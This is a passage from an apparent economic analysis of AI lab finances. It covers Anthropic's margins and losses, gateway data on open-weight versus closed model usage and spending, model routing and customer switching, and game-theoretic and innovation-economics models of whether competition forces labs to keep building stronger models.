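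These floors leave out the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies. More than 40% of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much each one keeps. If the cloud companies kept a fifth of those sales, the margin would fall by about nine percentage points.

Anthropic swung from an operating profit to a $567 million loss in the third quarter, as its computing costs rose by 77% while its revenue rose by 47%, to $16,956 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company mainly blames the $5.0 billion it spent on computing rented at short notice, about half of its computing bill for the quarter, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Anthropic also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to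 charity with shares. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Price pressure played a smaller part. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts cost Anthropic about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. But its cheaper Opus 5.5 went on sale only nine days before the quarter ended, so most of that model's effect will come later. Excluding share-based pay and the donations, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

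Anthropic also can't adjust its costs quickly when customers leave. It contracts for most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it with an airline that has to pay for its leased planes whether or not it fills the seats. When an overtaken model loses customers, its lab therefore saves on serving costs only if it has other work for the chips. Labs usually do, because researchers and newer models can use them, but a lab that stopped developing models would have less. Anthropic is also increasingly replacing cloud services with long equipment leases. It spreads the cost of leased equipment over several years, so its reported profits will be harder to compare with earlier ones.

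### From a company's profit to a model's

Labs do not publish margins for each model, so anyone estimating how fast a model's earnings fall after release has to infer it from prices, costs and revenue for the company as a whole. Anthropic's filing omits even the number of tokens the company sold and its revenue and cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly want American regulators to require these figures, just as they require oil producers to report barrels sold, average price and production cost per barrel.

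Prices are the easiest part to observe, and labs rarely change the price of a model already on sale, so the decay in its earnings must come mostly from customers leaving. Serving cost is harder to observe. An outsider can estimate it from what hosts charge for an open-weight model of similar ability, assuming the closed model costs about as much to run. But closed labs don't publish the size of their models, and a model that uses ten times as many parameters for each token may cost at least ten times as much to serve, so the same price could leave a lab with a huge margin or almost none.

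Azeem Azhar, who runs Exponential View, reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (2026) that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. This doesn't show that models earn money only briefly, because a company growing this fast would have a similar figure even if nobody ever left an older model. Anthropic took in about $2.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If those customers had kept spending the same amount on the same models, those models would have brought in 18% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and newer ones the other 82%.

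Applied to third-quarter revenue, the same reasoning leaves the older models with 28%, so if Azhar's figure is for that quarter, some customers must have cut their spending on them. Most of that money seems to have gone to newer Claude models. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers Anthropic already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much with it by September 30. An older model can lose revenue to a newer one this way without the lab losing any. The shift also makes the attribution problem worse, because the newer model's revenue includes spending by customers whom the older one attracted.

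Replacing its own model costs a lab money when the new one is cheaper to use. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that customers pay 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. If Opus 5.5's serving cost per task also fell by 40%, Anthropic would keep the same percentage margin but earn 40% less gross profit per task. Customers would then have to run two thirds more tasks on Opus 5.5 than they ran on Opus 5 for Anthropic to earn the same total gross profit.

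## Who still pays for the best model

The argument that labs must keep building stronger models assumes that customers pay a premium only for the best model and leave as soon as another overtakes it. Sales records from 2025 and 2026 partly support this. Customers pay a large premium for models near the top, but they send most of their tokens to much cheaper ones.

### What businesses bought in 2025

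Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, scraped daily token counts for each model from OpenRouter's website and studied individual firms' usage on Azure, the cloud run by Microsoft, where two of the four researchers work. They compared models' abilities using Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which had scores for only half the models on OpenRouter, but those models processed 87% of the tokens.

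Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score, yet they stayed below 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. Closed models must therefore have offered something that the score doesn't measure. It may have been another kind of ability, since open-weight models lag further behind on private tests and long tasks. It may also have been reliability, or trust in the company handling the customer's data. In a second version, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again put the price difference at about 90%, this time using only OpenRouter's records.

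Few customers bought the strongest models. On both OpenRouter and Azure, when tokens are ranked by the score of the model that processed them, even those at the 90th percentile went to models that scored well below the best one available. Customers used much weaker models for role-play and translation than for programming, where they stayed close to the frontier. But programming made up nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens, so even if every token in the top tenth was for programming, about four fifths of programming tokens went to models below the 90th percentile.

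The researchers also estimated how strongly customers respond to price. Among companies hosting the same model, they compared day-to-day changes in each host's price with changes in the tokens it sold. The elasticity was just above one, so a host that cut its price by 1% sold slightly over 1% more tokens.

When elasticity is one, a price cut leaves the seller's revenue unchanged but raises its costs. Suppose a seller takes in $100 and spends $40 on serving. If it halves its price and sells twice as many tokens, it still takes in $100 but now spends $80, so its gross profit falls from $60 to $20. The estimate also counts customers who switched hosts, so total demand for tokens probably responds less than this in the short run.

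Over a longer period, demand has grown much faster than prices have fallen. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that from early January to late November, the average price per token fell 84% and the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold, so spending grew 8.4-fold. Some of that growth would have happened at any price, because agents improved and new customers arrived. The growth therefore doesn't contradict the low price elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found over periods of days.

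On Azure, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. The share using several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still put over 90% of their use on one model. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were trying out alternatives, not dividing up their work. Azure didn't sell Anthropic's models at the time, so the data would overstate how much a firm relied on one model if it also used Claude elsewhere.

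### Who gets the tokens and who gets the money

Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. OpenRouter attributes the rise partly to these models becoming good enough to run agents. If that is right, much of the reluctance to use them in 2025 was about the quality of their work, because the reluctance faded within months of better open-weight models coming out.

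Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that open-weight models processed more than half of the tokens on Vercel's gateway for the first time in August. Spending on the gateway, which Vercel also publishes, changed much less.

| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | 61% |
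| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

In August, closed models accounted for 86% of spending and 44% of tokens, and open-weight models for the other 14% and 56%, so a closed token cost about 7.8 times as much on average (86/44 divided by 14/56). The open-weight share of tokens kept rising, and the German technology news site heise online (2026) reported in October that it had passed 70% on Vercel.

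Token counts exaggerate how much of the work cheap models do. The average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Most of an agent's tokens are input the model has already read, and an output token costs about 28 times as much as a cached input token. A cheap model running a repetitive agent can therefore process a very large number of tokens while doing little that anyone would pay much for. Spending exaggerates the work done by expensive models, because it gives an expensive answer more weight than an equally good cheap one.

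Closed labs have lost share on OpenRouter, but their income there has grown. Total spending on the platform grew 8.4-fold between January and late November, and closed models still account for nearly three quarters of it. Even if closed labs had received all of the spending in January, their income would have grown about sixfold. But weekly spending has grown more slowly than token use since early October, and OpenRouter suggests customers may have started managing their costs more carefully.

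Vercel attributes the split to customers paying more where mistakes do more harm. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, the uses Vercel considers most consequential. A personal assistant can run on a cheap model because its user will notice an error and correct it.

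The explanation is plausible, but Vercel's data don't always fit it. Back-office agents were the most expensive use per token in June, with 5% of tokens and 14% of spending. Two months earlier, Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) put them at 15% of tokens and 6% of spending, which made them cheaper per token than personal assistants. The cost of a back-office mistake can hardly have changed that much in two months, so the shift probably came from a change in the mix of customers or in the way Vercel sorted them.

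### Splitting a job between models

Customers can also use both kinds of model on the same job through routing, in which a program sends routine steps to a cheap model and hard steps to an expensive one. In Vercel's example, a large team might use a cheap model to work out what the user wants, a frontier model for difficult reasoning, a fast model to write summaries, and another model to read screenshots.

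Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gives an example of a job that costs about $10,000 with one model and $1,339 with two, a saving of 87%. To see what that means for the lab selling the expensive model, suppose that the cheap model can do the same work for a tenth of the price, in line with the difference that Demirer and colleagues found. If the expensive model does a fraction f of the work, then:

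cost = $10,000 × (f + 0.1 × (1 − f))

A total of $1,339 means f is about 4%. The expensive model's maker would earn about $380 from a job that would otherwise have brought in $10,000, while the cheap model's maker would earn about $960. The first maker would keep its customer and its price per token but lose 96% of its income from that job. However, some customers would never have paid $10,000, so the $380 from each of them would be additional income.

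A router can find out which steps are hard by letting the cheap model try each one first, checking its work, and calling the expensive model only if the attempt fails. If the cheap model costs c, the expensive one costs C, and the cheap one succeeds with probability s, the expected cost is c + (1 − s) × C, ignoring the cost of checking. With a $1 model that succeeds 70% of the time and a $10 model behind it, the expected cost is $4. Routing saves money whenever s is greater than c/C, which is 10% here. This method works best for jobs that a computer can check, such as code with tests. When checking the answer is expensive, a customer who needs it to be right has a reason to pay for the expensive model from the start.

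Switching models in the middle of a job also costs money. Each model keeps its own cache, so a model that takes over has to read the whole history at the uncached price, which on OpenRouter averages nearly eight times the cached one. An agent that swaps models at every step could lose much of what it saves. Giving the second model a separate piece of work with short instructions is cheaper.

Several companies now sell routing as a feature. Cloudflare (2026) offers a router that picks a model by task and cost, and a tool that flags requests where the customer chose a more capable model than the task needs. Databricks, a data company, advertises that its router matches frontier quality on coding tasks at 30% lower cost. That saving is far below Cursor's 87%, and perhaps closer to what an ordinary customer should expect.

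A lab can keep more of its customers' spending if it also sells a cheap model. In July, GPT-5 nano, the cheapest model in its family, accounted for 85% of OpenAI's token growth on Vercel, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level. Anthropic had no comparably cheap model. Its cheapest cost about two thirds of the average price per token on Vercel's gateway, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), customers who wanted to cut costs sharply had to move that work to another lab's models. Even so, Anthropic's share of spending rose that month.

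### How easily customers switch

Customers on a gateway can change models with one line of code, and they often do. Among Vercel teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. With June's mix, the average price per token would have stayed flat in July, but it fell 13.6%. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that it fell another 23.2% in August. Not every team spent less per token, though. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30% in July, while another quarter paid at least 20% more.

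Most customers don't stay with one model for long. Tunguz estimates that models keep between just under 10% and about 40% of their customers after five months, while ordinary business software keeps roughly 90%. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel data from November in which models have a half-life of six weeks and most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If a model's gross profit halved every six weeks from release, the formula in the previous section would limit its lifetime gross profit to about two months' worth at the initial rate.

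That would ruin almost any lab, but it overstates the loss. Vercel's total volume grew 59% in July. If the half-life describes a model's share of traffic, then at that growth rate, a model that lost half its share in six weeks would still process about 95% as many tokens as before.

Much of the switching also happens between models from the same lab. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over most of the Sonnet family's traffic within its first full month, although the older versions were still available. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, when new Sonnet models took customers mainly from earlier Sonnets and had little effect on other labs. Some successful models took few customers from other models at first. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, use of its older models fell only slightly, and Vercel concluded that the demand was new.

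The records can't show how many customers would have stayed with an older model if its lab had offered no successor, because the successful labs kept releasing new models.

A suspension in June came close to testing customers' loyalty to one model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and suspended it three days later to comply with an American export-control order, which the government lifted at the end of the month. When the model came back, daily use returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. That share doesn't show disloyalty, because few teams had had time to try Fable 5 before the suspension, so most of July's users were bound to be new.

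Google's losses are stronger evidence. Its share of Vercel's tokens fell from 38% in April to 11% in July, and most of the share it lost in July went to DeepSeek, which had overtaken it with a cheaper model. Much of Google's volume had come from personal assistants and other consumer uses, where a wrong answer does little harm and customers have less reason to pay extra.

Vercel's largest teams, those sending at least 10 million requests a month, regularly use 35 different models on average, but they could still send nearly all their requests to one. Vercel counts a model as in regular use once a team sends it 100 requests in a month, which for such a team is at most one request in 100,000. Vercel's figure and the finding that most firms on Azure put over 90% of their use on one model can therefore both be true. The samples also differ, because the Azure data end in June 2025 and probably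 include more established companies.

### What the gateways miss

The gateways OpenRouter and Vercel attract customers who want to be able to switch models. A company that has settled on one lab has little reason to pay for a gateway and usually buys from the lab or through its own cloud provider. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and many are young companies. Data from both gateways therefore probably overstates how readily the average business changes models. It also leaves out monthly subscriptions to apps such as ChatGPT and Claude, where customers who switch have to change their habits.

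OpenRouter's users are also a small part of the market. OpenRouter processed 182 trillion tokens in the week of November 9. Agents used 79% of the tokens that month, at about 12 cents per million, while people paid 41 cents per million. If all the other tokens cost 41 cents per million, total spending that week was about $33 million. Anthropic alone took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter.

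Much open-weight use also happens outside the gateways. Fireworks alone processes at least 280 trillion tokens a week, more than OpenRouter did in the last full week of November. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines don't appear in anyone's figures. The gateways' estimates of open-weight models' share of the whole market could therefore be too high or too low.

Vercel values every request at the lab's list price, which ignores the discounts that large customers negotiate. If Anthropic gives bigger discounts than its rivals, its true share of spending is smaller than 64%. Vercel's figures for June and July count a token as open-weight only if it went to one of four Chinese labs serving their own models. This leaves out Alibaba's Qwen and all open-weight models hosted by companies other than their developers.

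Surveys avoid some of these problems but have others. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies about the models they used and found that spending was consolidating around a few strong closed models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which it named the new market leader. Still, its survey and the data from both gateways show that most of the money went to closed models, and Anthropic's revenue could hardly have grown so fast otherwise.

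### Close to the top, or far below it

Customers pay a premium for models other than the best one, and a lab can earn more from its second-best model than from its best. On Vercel in July, customers spent more on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 than on any other model, including Fable 5, which was stronger and cost twice as much. Fable 5 accounted for 13% of all spending there. A month after launch, it accounted for only 11% of Anthropic's revenue, according to figures from the business-spending company Ramp that Tunguz cites.

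Customers will also pay more for a better open-weight model. On Vercel, Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, yet they accounted for nearly all of the increase in open-weight spending in July. Their gains came mostly at Google's expense. Anthropic charged 4.4 times the average price of other labs' tokens that month, up from 3.4 times in June, and still increased its share of spending.

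Most work doesn't need a model near the frontier. In the week of August 10, the models that handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens scored on average 77% as high as the frontier and cost about a fortieth as much as Fable 5, by Tunguz's calculation. A lab with a trailing model would find plenty of demand there, but it would have to compete with hosts that have no research costs to recover. Open-weight models received a quarter of the spending on OpenRouter in the week of November 9, perhaps $8 million, split among all the hosts that served them. Google's experience suggests that customers in this part of the market leave quickly when someone offers a lower price.

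Jesse Zhang, who runs the AI company Decagon, argues that businesses move an AI system to lighter, cheaper models once it is mature, as his own company does, according to The State of AI's *Open Source Is Winning the Token War*. If so, a lab selling expensive models eventually loses each kind of work and depends on customers bringing it new and harder jobs. Its current model may be enough for some of those jobs, because businesses are still finding uses for it. The lab would need a stronger model once it ran out of new jobs that its current one could do better than the cheap models.

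## What economic theory says about price competition and innovation

Other firms spent heavily on products that rivals soon matched before AI labs did, and economists have long studied how such competition affects prices and research. Their theories give reasons why a lab facing cheap rivals would keep building stronger models, but also conditions under which it would do better to stop.

### When products are identical

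Suppose two labs sell equally good models that cost $2 per million tokens to serve, and both charge $10. If one lab cuts its price to $9.90, it wins every customer. The other replies with $9.80, and the cuts go on until both charge $2. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Two sellers are enough to bring the price down to the serving cost, and neither then earns anything to pay for research. A lab that could serve its model for $1.50 could charge just under $2 and keep almost 50 cents per million tokens.

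Companies that host the same open-weight model come close to the situation Bertrand described. His result requires customers who see no difference between the products and can switch freely, and sellers with enough capacity to serve everyone who comes for the lower price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) points out that a lab short of computing power might find it extremely expensive to serve each extra customer, which would leave customers tied to the lab they already use.

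Taken literally, Bertrand competition would not force labs to build stronger models. If rivals could match every new model on the day it came out, price competition would keep any lab from recovering its research costs, so none would have a reason to build the next one.

### When one product is better

Shaked and Sutton (1982) showed in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* that firms can escape this outcome by selling products of different quality. In their model, firms first decide whether to enter a market, then how good a product to make, and finally what to charge. Buyers agree on which product is best but have different incomes. A buyer with income t who pays p for a product of quality u gets satisfaction of u × (t − p), so richer buyers will pay more for quality. Shaked and Sutton assume that the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the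 poorest. If two firms enter, they choose different qualities and both make a profit.

To apply their formulas to an invented example, suppose incomes run from 1 to 3, buying nothing counts as a quality of 1, and one firm sells the best product anyone can make, with a quality of 6. The table shows both firms' earnings, before development costs, for different choices by the second firm.

| Second firm's quality | Second firm earns | First firm earns |
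|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.19 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, if it were possible | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The second firm does best at a quality of about 2.1, far below the leader, because firms with similar products have to compete on price. Shaked and Sutton rule out the last row by assuming that quality has a ceiling. Without one, the second firm could double its earnings by overtaking the first, whose earnings would almost vanish. Nobody has found such a ceiling for AI models, so a leading lab can't count on staying ahead as the first firm does here, if overtaking it is worth the cost of the research.

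In this example, an open-weight model might raise the quality available for free from 1 to 2. Hardly anyone would then pay much for a product of quality 2.1, so the second firm's best choice of quality rises to about 3, where it earns 0.11. The leader's earnings fall to 1.39. Competition from the free model therefore pushes the weaker firm to improve its product, but both firms earn less.

With three or more firms, Shaked and Sutton find that all of them end up at the top quality and the price falls to zero, because the lowest-quality firm earns nothing and no firm wants to be in that position. Only two firms can profit because the model assumes a narrow range of incomes, and Shaked and Sutton note that a wider range leaves room for more. AI buyers seem to vary far more than the buyers in the model. Du found that one vendor's prices could differ 200-fold between its models, about ten times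 more than its costs did. That much variety among buyers should support several labs selling at different quality levels, although the theory doesn't predict how many.

### When a new product replaces an old one

A firm that already earns a good profit has less to gain from inventing something. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a secure monopolist and an inventor who licenses to a competitive industry would each gain from inventing a cheaper way to make an existing product. The monopolist gains only the increase in its profit, while the inventor has no existing profit to lose.

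Suppose customers buy 10 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 6 to make. The monopolist charges 8, sells 2 units and earns 4. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 5, the monopolist's best price is 7.50, and it sells 2.5 units and earns 6.25, a gain of 2.25. In the competitive industry, the price was already 6 and firms sold 4 units. The inventor can charge these firms 1 per unit to use the cheaper method and earn 4.

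If a bigger invention cuts the unit cost to 1, the monopolist gains 16.25 and the inventor 20.25. The inventor's reward is 78% larger than the monopolist's for the small invention but only 25% larger for the big one. The monopolist therefore has a weaker incentive to innovate than the inventor, especially for small improvements.

Arrow's monopolist is a firm that no newcomer can challenge. He thought a firm with a temporary lead, which other inventors could overtake, was closer to a competitive firm. Frontier labs are more like this second firm, because rivals will overtake a lab's model whether or not the lab replaces it. Cheap competition lowers what a lab can expect to earn from its current model, so the lab gives up less by replacing it and has more reason to build a stronger one.

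Arrow's ranking doesn't always hold when the innovation is a new product rather than a cheaper way of making an old one. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopolist that sells both an old product and a new one with an innovator whose rival sells the old one. The monopolist has the stronger incentive to innovate if the new product is better. One likely reason is that a firm selling both can keep the old product's price up, whereas a rival would cut it. A lab that sells both a flagship and a cheaper model has some of this control over prices, but only until other labs match the cheaper model.

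### Close rivals and laggards

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) offers the theory closest to the AI race. In its model, two firms share an industry and are either level or one step apart. A firm chooses its research effort n, which is its chance per period of moving up a step and costs n²/2. A follower can also catch up by copying, at a rate h, without doing any research.

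The leader earns π and the follower earns nothing. Level firms each earn nothing if they compete fully on price, or half of π if they collude completely. A firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much more it would earn afterwards than it earns now. When level firms compete fiercely on price, they earn little, so each gains a lot by moving ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. The same competition gives a follower little reason to catch up, because it would only become level with the leader and still earn little.

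If c runs from 0.5 under complete collusion to 1 under full price competition, the amounts of research are:

level firm's effort: n = √(h² + 2cπ) − h

follower's effort: m = √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n

If π = 0.5 and there is no copying, going from complete collusion to full competition raises each level firm's research effort from 0.71 to 1.00 and lowers the follower's from 0.52 to 0.41. So followers do less research in this theory, but they don't stop entirely.

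The combined effect is an inverted U. More competition speeds up innovation when there is little to begin with. When competition is already intense, adding more slows innovation, because industries spend most of their time with one firm ahead and a discouraged follower behind. Aghion and colleagues tested this on the patents of 311 firms listed in London, covering 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked near the middle of the range of competition. The pattern held when they used privatisations, European trade reforms and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation hadn't caused.

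Industries such as steel, textiles and cars are very different from AI, and patents capture only some innovation. The evidence still supports the idea that firms do the most research when they are closely matched, as the leading American labs are. The idea fits the open-weight labs less well, because they trail the leaders and earn less per token but keep investing, partly for reasons other than profit from selling models.

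### How copying cuts both ways

The same two formulas show what copying does to research. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, also worked out how fast the best product in the industry improves. Only level firms push it forward, because in this version of the theory a leader can't get more than one step ahead. The number of steps forward per period is:

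speed = 2n × (m + h) / (2n + m + h)

The table applies the formulas with full price competition and π = 0.5. At a copying rate of 1, a follower that relied only on copying would catch up with the leader after one period on average.

| Copying rate h | Level firm's effort n | Follower's effort m | Steps forward per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
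| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Faster copying always lowers the research effort of firms that are level with each other, because any lead they win will be shorter. But a little copying speeds up progress overall, because the firms spend more time level, which is when both try to move ahead. Beyond a certain point the shorter lead matters more, and progress slows. When Aghion and colleagues let the leader get any distance ahead, progress usually rose and then fell in the same way as copying got faster. The exceptions were some cases of almost perfect price competition, in which any amount of copying slowed progress. Very fast copying always drove progress towards zero.

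The periods in the table don't correspond to any number of months, so we can't use it to judge whether a catch-up time of four months is fast or slow. It also leaves out the chance that a follower will overtake the leader without first drawing level, and the benefits to a leader of pulling further ahead, both of which matter for AI.

Copying can spread without any organized effort. Arrow observed that a buyer of information can reproduce it at little or no cost, that using information productively reveals some of it, and that employees take it with them when they change jobs. He doubted that even complicated patent laws could prevent this, and concluded that private firms would invest too little in research. The worry that cheap rivals force labs to do too much research therefore depends on limits to copying, which Arrow's argument suggests are fragile.

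### Setting prices against an open-weight rival

Recent work applies this kind of reasoning to AI. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) analyses a single seller whose customers differ in how many tasks they have and how much they value getting each one right. Under the paper's assumptions, one number summarises each customer's demand for computing, so the seller can offer a menu of plans and let customers choose among them. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2026) adds competition from open-source models.

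In *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), Smolin describes how customers who place a low value on the work move to the open-source model, while those who place a high value on it stay with the closed one. The closed lab cuts prices for those in between, because they are the most tempted to leave or to split their work between the two models. This theory is about pricing a given set of models, so it doesn't cover whether the lab should build a better one.

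Actual price changes loosely fit the theory. Du found that closed labs cut their prices measurably after each major open-source release. But price competition explains almost none of the decline in frontier models' share of spending on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the first-year decline to newer models from rival firms.

An open-weight rival can reduce a lab's income without reducing its reward for improving. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* derives this result for investment in safety, but the same arithmetic applies to capability. Suppose a lab's model is worth 10 to a customer whose best alternative is worth 3. The lab can charge up to 7. If an open-weight model raises the value of the alternative to 6, the lab can charge at most 4. In both cases, an improvement worth 2 to the customer would let the lab charge 2 more.

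This changes if the open-weight model copies the improvement. The customer's alternative is then worth 2 more as well, so the lab can't charge anything extra. A free rival that improves at its own pace lowers what a lab earns without improving its model, but a rival that quickly copies everything the lab does also removes the reward for improving it.

Customers' experience with a lab's model can protect the lab from competition even if it doesn't improve the model. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a lab that sells to a company building an application, such as a coding tool. A rival's model arrives in the second of two periods. By then the company has learned to use the first lab's model well, which makes it cheaper to stay.

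The lab's best strategy depends on how much the company learns. If it learns little, the lab charges a high fee and accepts that the company will leave. If it learns more, the lab keeps the high fee but publishes less technical information, because that information would also make the rival's model easier to adopt. If it learns a lot, the lab starts with a low fee so that the company uses the model heavily, gains experience and stays.

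Xu and colleagues find that the lab has more trouble keeping a customer whose experience carries over to other models. Customers on OpenRouter and Vercel change models so readily that much of their experience probably carries over. A large company that has fitted one lab's tools into its systems may be more like the customer in the theory. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) lists other protections for an established lab, including bundled products, trusted contracts and private user data. It treats the advantage from private data as uncertain because nobody knows how well distillation can reproduce that advantage.

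### A game between two labs

A simple game combines these effects. Two labs each choose to advance by building a stronger model or to hold by continuing to sell the one they have. The numbers are invented profits after research costs, with a lab's own profit first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Lab advances | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the rival holds, the lab earns 8 by advancing and 6 by holding. If the rival advances, the lab earns 3 by advancing and 1 by holding. Advancing is better either way, so both labs advance and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if neither had advanced. People have this situation in mind when they say that competition forces labs to keep going.

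Zhang and colleagues have estimated how much worse it is to hold alone than to hold together. In their account of demand, a lab that stops improving loses its share of sales at this yearly rate:

rate of loss = customers' sensitivity to ability × (1 − lab's share) × yearly growth in rivals' ability

With a sensitivity of 2.74, a share of 0.27 and growth of 1.03, a lab that stopped building stronger models while its rivals continued would lose share at a rate of about 2.07 per year. After one year it would keep about 13% of its original share (e^−2.07). If every closed lab stopped, each would lose share only to open-weight models, at a rate of 0.53, and would keep about 59%. On these estimates, most of the pressure on a leading lab comes from other closed labs, not from open-weight models.

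Both estimates are for OpenRouter's customers, and the second assumes that open-weight models would keep improving as fast as before. Their progress might slow without new closed models to learn from. Zhang and colleagues also simulated labs choosing when to release models, and found that a cartel would release them less often than competing labs do. The best pace for customers and labs combined was faster than that of competing labs, but this calculation leaves out any danger from more capable AI.

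The outcome of the two-lab game depends on the payoffs when only one lab advances. In every row below, each lab still earns 6 if neither advances and 3 if both do.

| Case | Lab that advances alone | Lab that holds alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 1 | Both advance |
| Holding pays more | 8 | 4 | One advances, the other holds |
| Very fast copying | 2 | 5 | Both hold |
| Advancing pays less | 5 | 1 | Both hold or both advance |

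Suppose that loyal customers let a lab earn 4 instead of 1 when only its rival advances. A lab whose rival advances then does better to hold than to advance too and earn 3, so one lab can rationally stop while the other continues. Each would still prefer to be the one that advances and earns 8. If neither knows what the other will do, one equilibrium has each lab advancing with probability two-thirds, so both advance four times in nine.

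Now suppose copying is so fast that a lab advancing alone earns 2, while the lab that holds and copies it earns 5. Holding is then better whatever the rival does. Both labs hold and earn 6, because neither wants to pay for research that mostly benefits the other.

Copying therefore puts the most pressure on labs when it happens at a moderate speed, fast enough that an existing model soon loses its value but slow enough that a new one can earn a worthwhile profit first. AI seems to be in this range. Rivals match a new model within months, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that a lab's lead over other leading developers takes roughly 12 to 17 months to halve, and that the revenue it gains persists through its later models. Slower copying would still leave some pressure, because a rival could overtake a lab through its own research.

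One of two ways to change the game's outcome is to raise what a lab earns when it holds and its rival advances. In the example, those earnings have to rise from 1 to more than 3 before a lab would choose to hold.

The other is to lower what a lab gains by advancing alone, from 8 to less than 6. Both labs could then hold, but this isn't guaranteed. If advancing alone yields 5 and holding alone still yields 1, each lab wants to do whatever the other does. A lab that thinks its rival will advance with probability q expects 6 − 5q from holding and 5 − 2q from advancing, so it will hold only if q is below one third.

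Some measures, such as better protection against distillation, would help a lab earn more from its present model but also raise the reward for building the next one. If such protection raised the payoff for holding alone from 1 to 2 and the payoff for advancing alone from 8 to 10, both labs would be better protected, but both would still advance.

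## What happens to a lab that slows down or stops

In the two-lab game, a lab that kept its current model while its rival built a stronger one still earned something. Whether a real lab could survive on those earnings depends on its debts and what its owners expect. People who say that competition forces labs to keep building stronger models can mean very different things by "forces".

### Four meanings of "forced"

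A lab that stopped might go bankrupt because its income would no longer cover serving costs, staff and rent. It might cover those bills but be unable to repay its loans or pay for the computing it has ordered. Even if it paid everyone, its share price might collapse, which would make it harder to raise money and to keep staff it pays partly in shares. Or it might simply earn less than it would have by carrying on.

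A lab has no choice but to keep building stronger models if slowing down or stopping would bankrupt it or leave it unable to pay its debts. If the result would only be a lower share price, managers can accept that, as long as shareholders can't remove them. If building stronger models is merely more profitable, the lab is no more forced to do it than any other company is forced to choose its more profitable plan.

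### Living off the last model

Suppose a lab is earning gross profit at a rate of $10 billion a year when it ends all research, and the rate then halves every year as customers leave. Its gross profit is $7.2 billion in the first year, $3.6 billion in the second and $1.8 billion in the third. By the formula for a model's earning life, the total approaches $14.4 billion.

If staff and offices cost $2 billion a year, the lab should close after about two years and four months, when its annual gross profit has fallen to the same amount. By then it will have earned $11.5 billion in gross profit and spent $4.6 billion on staff and offices, leaving $6.9 billion. If it owed $5 billion, it could repay all of it, and its owners would share the rest. A lab with the same model and customers that owed $20 billion would go bankrupt.

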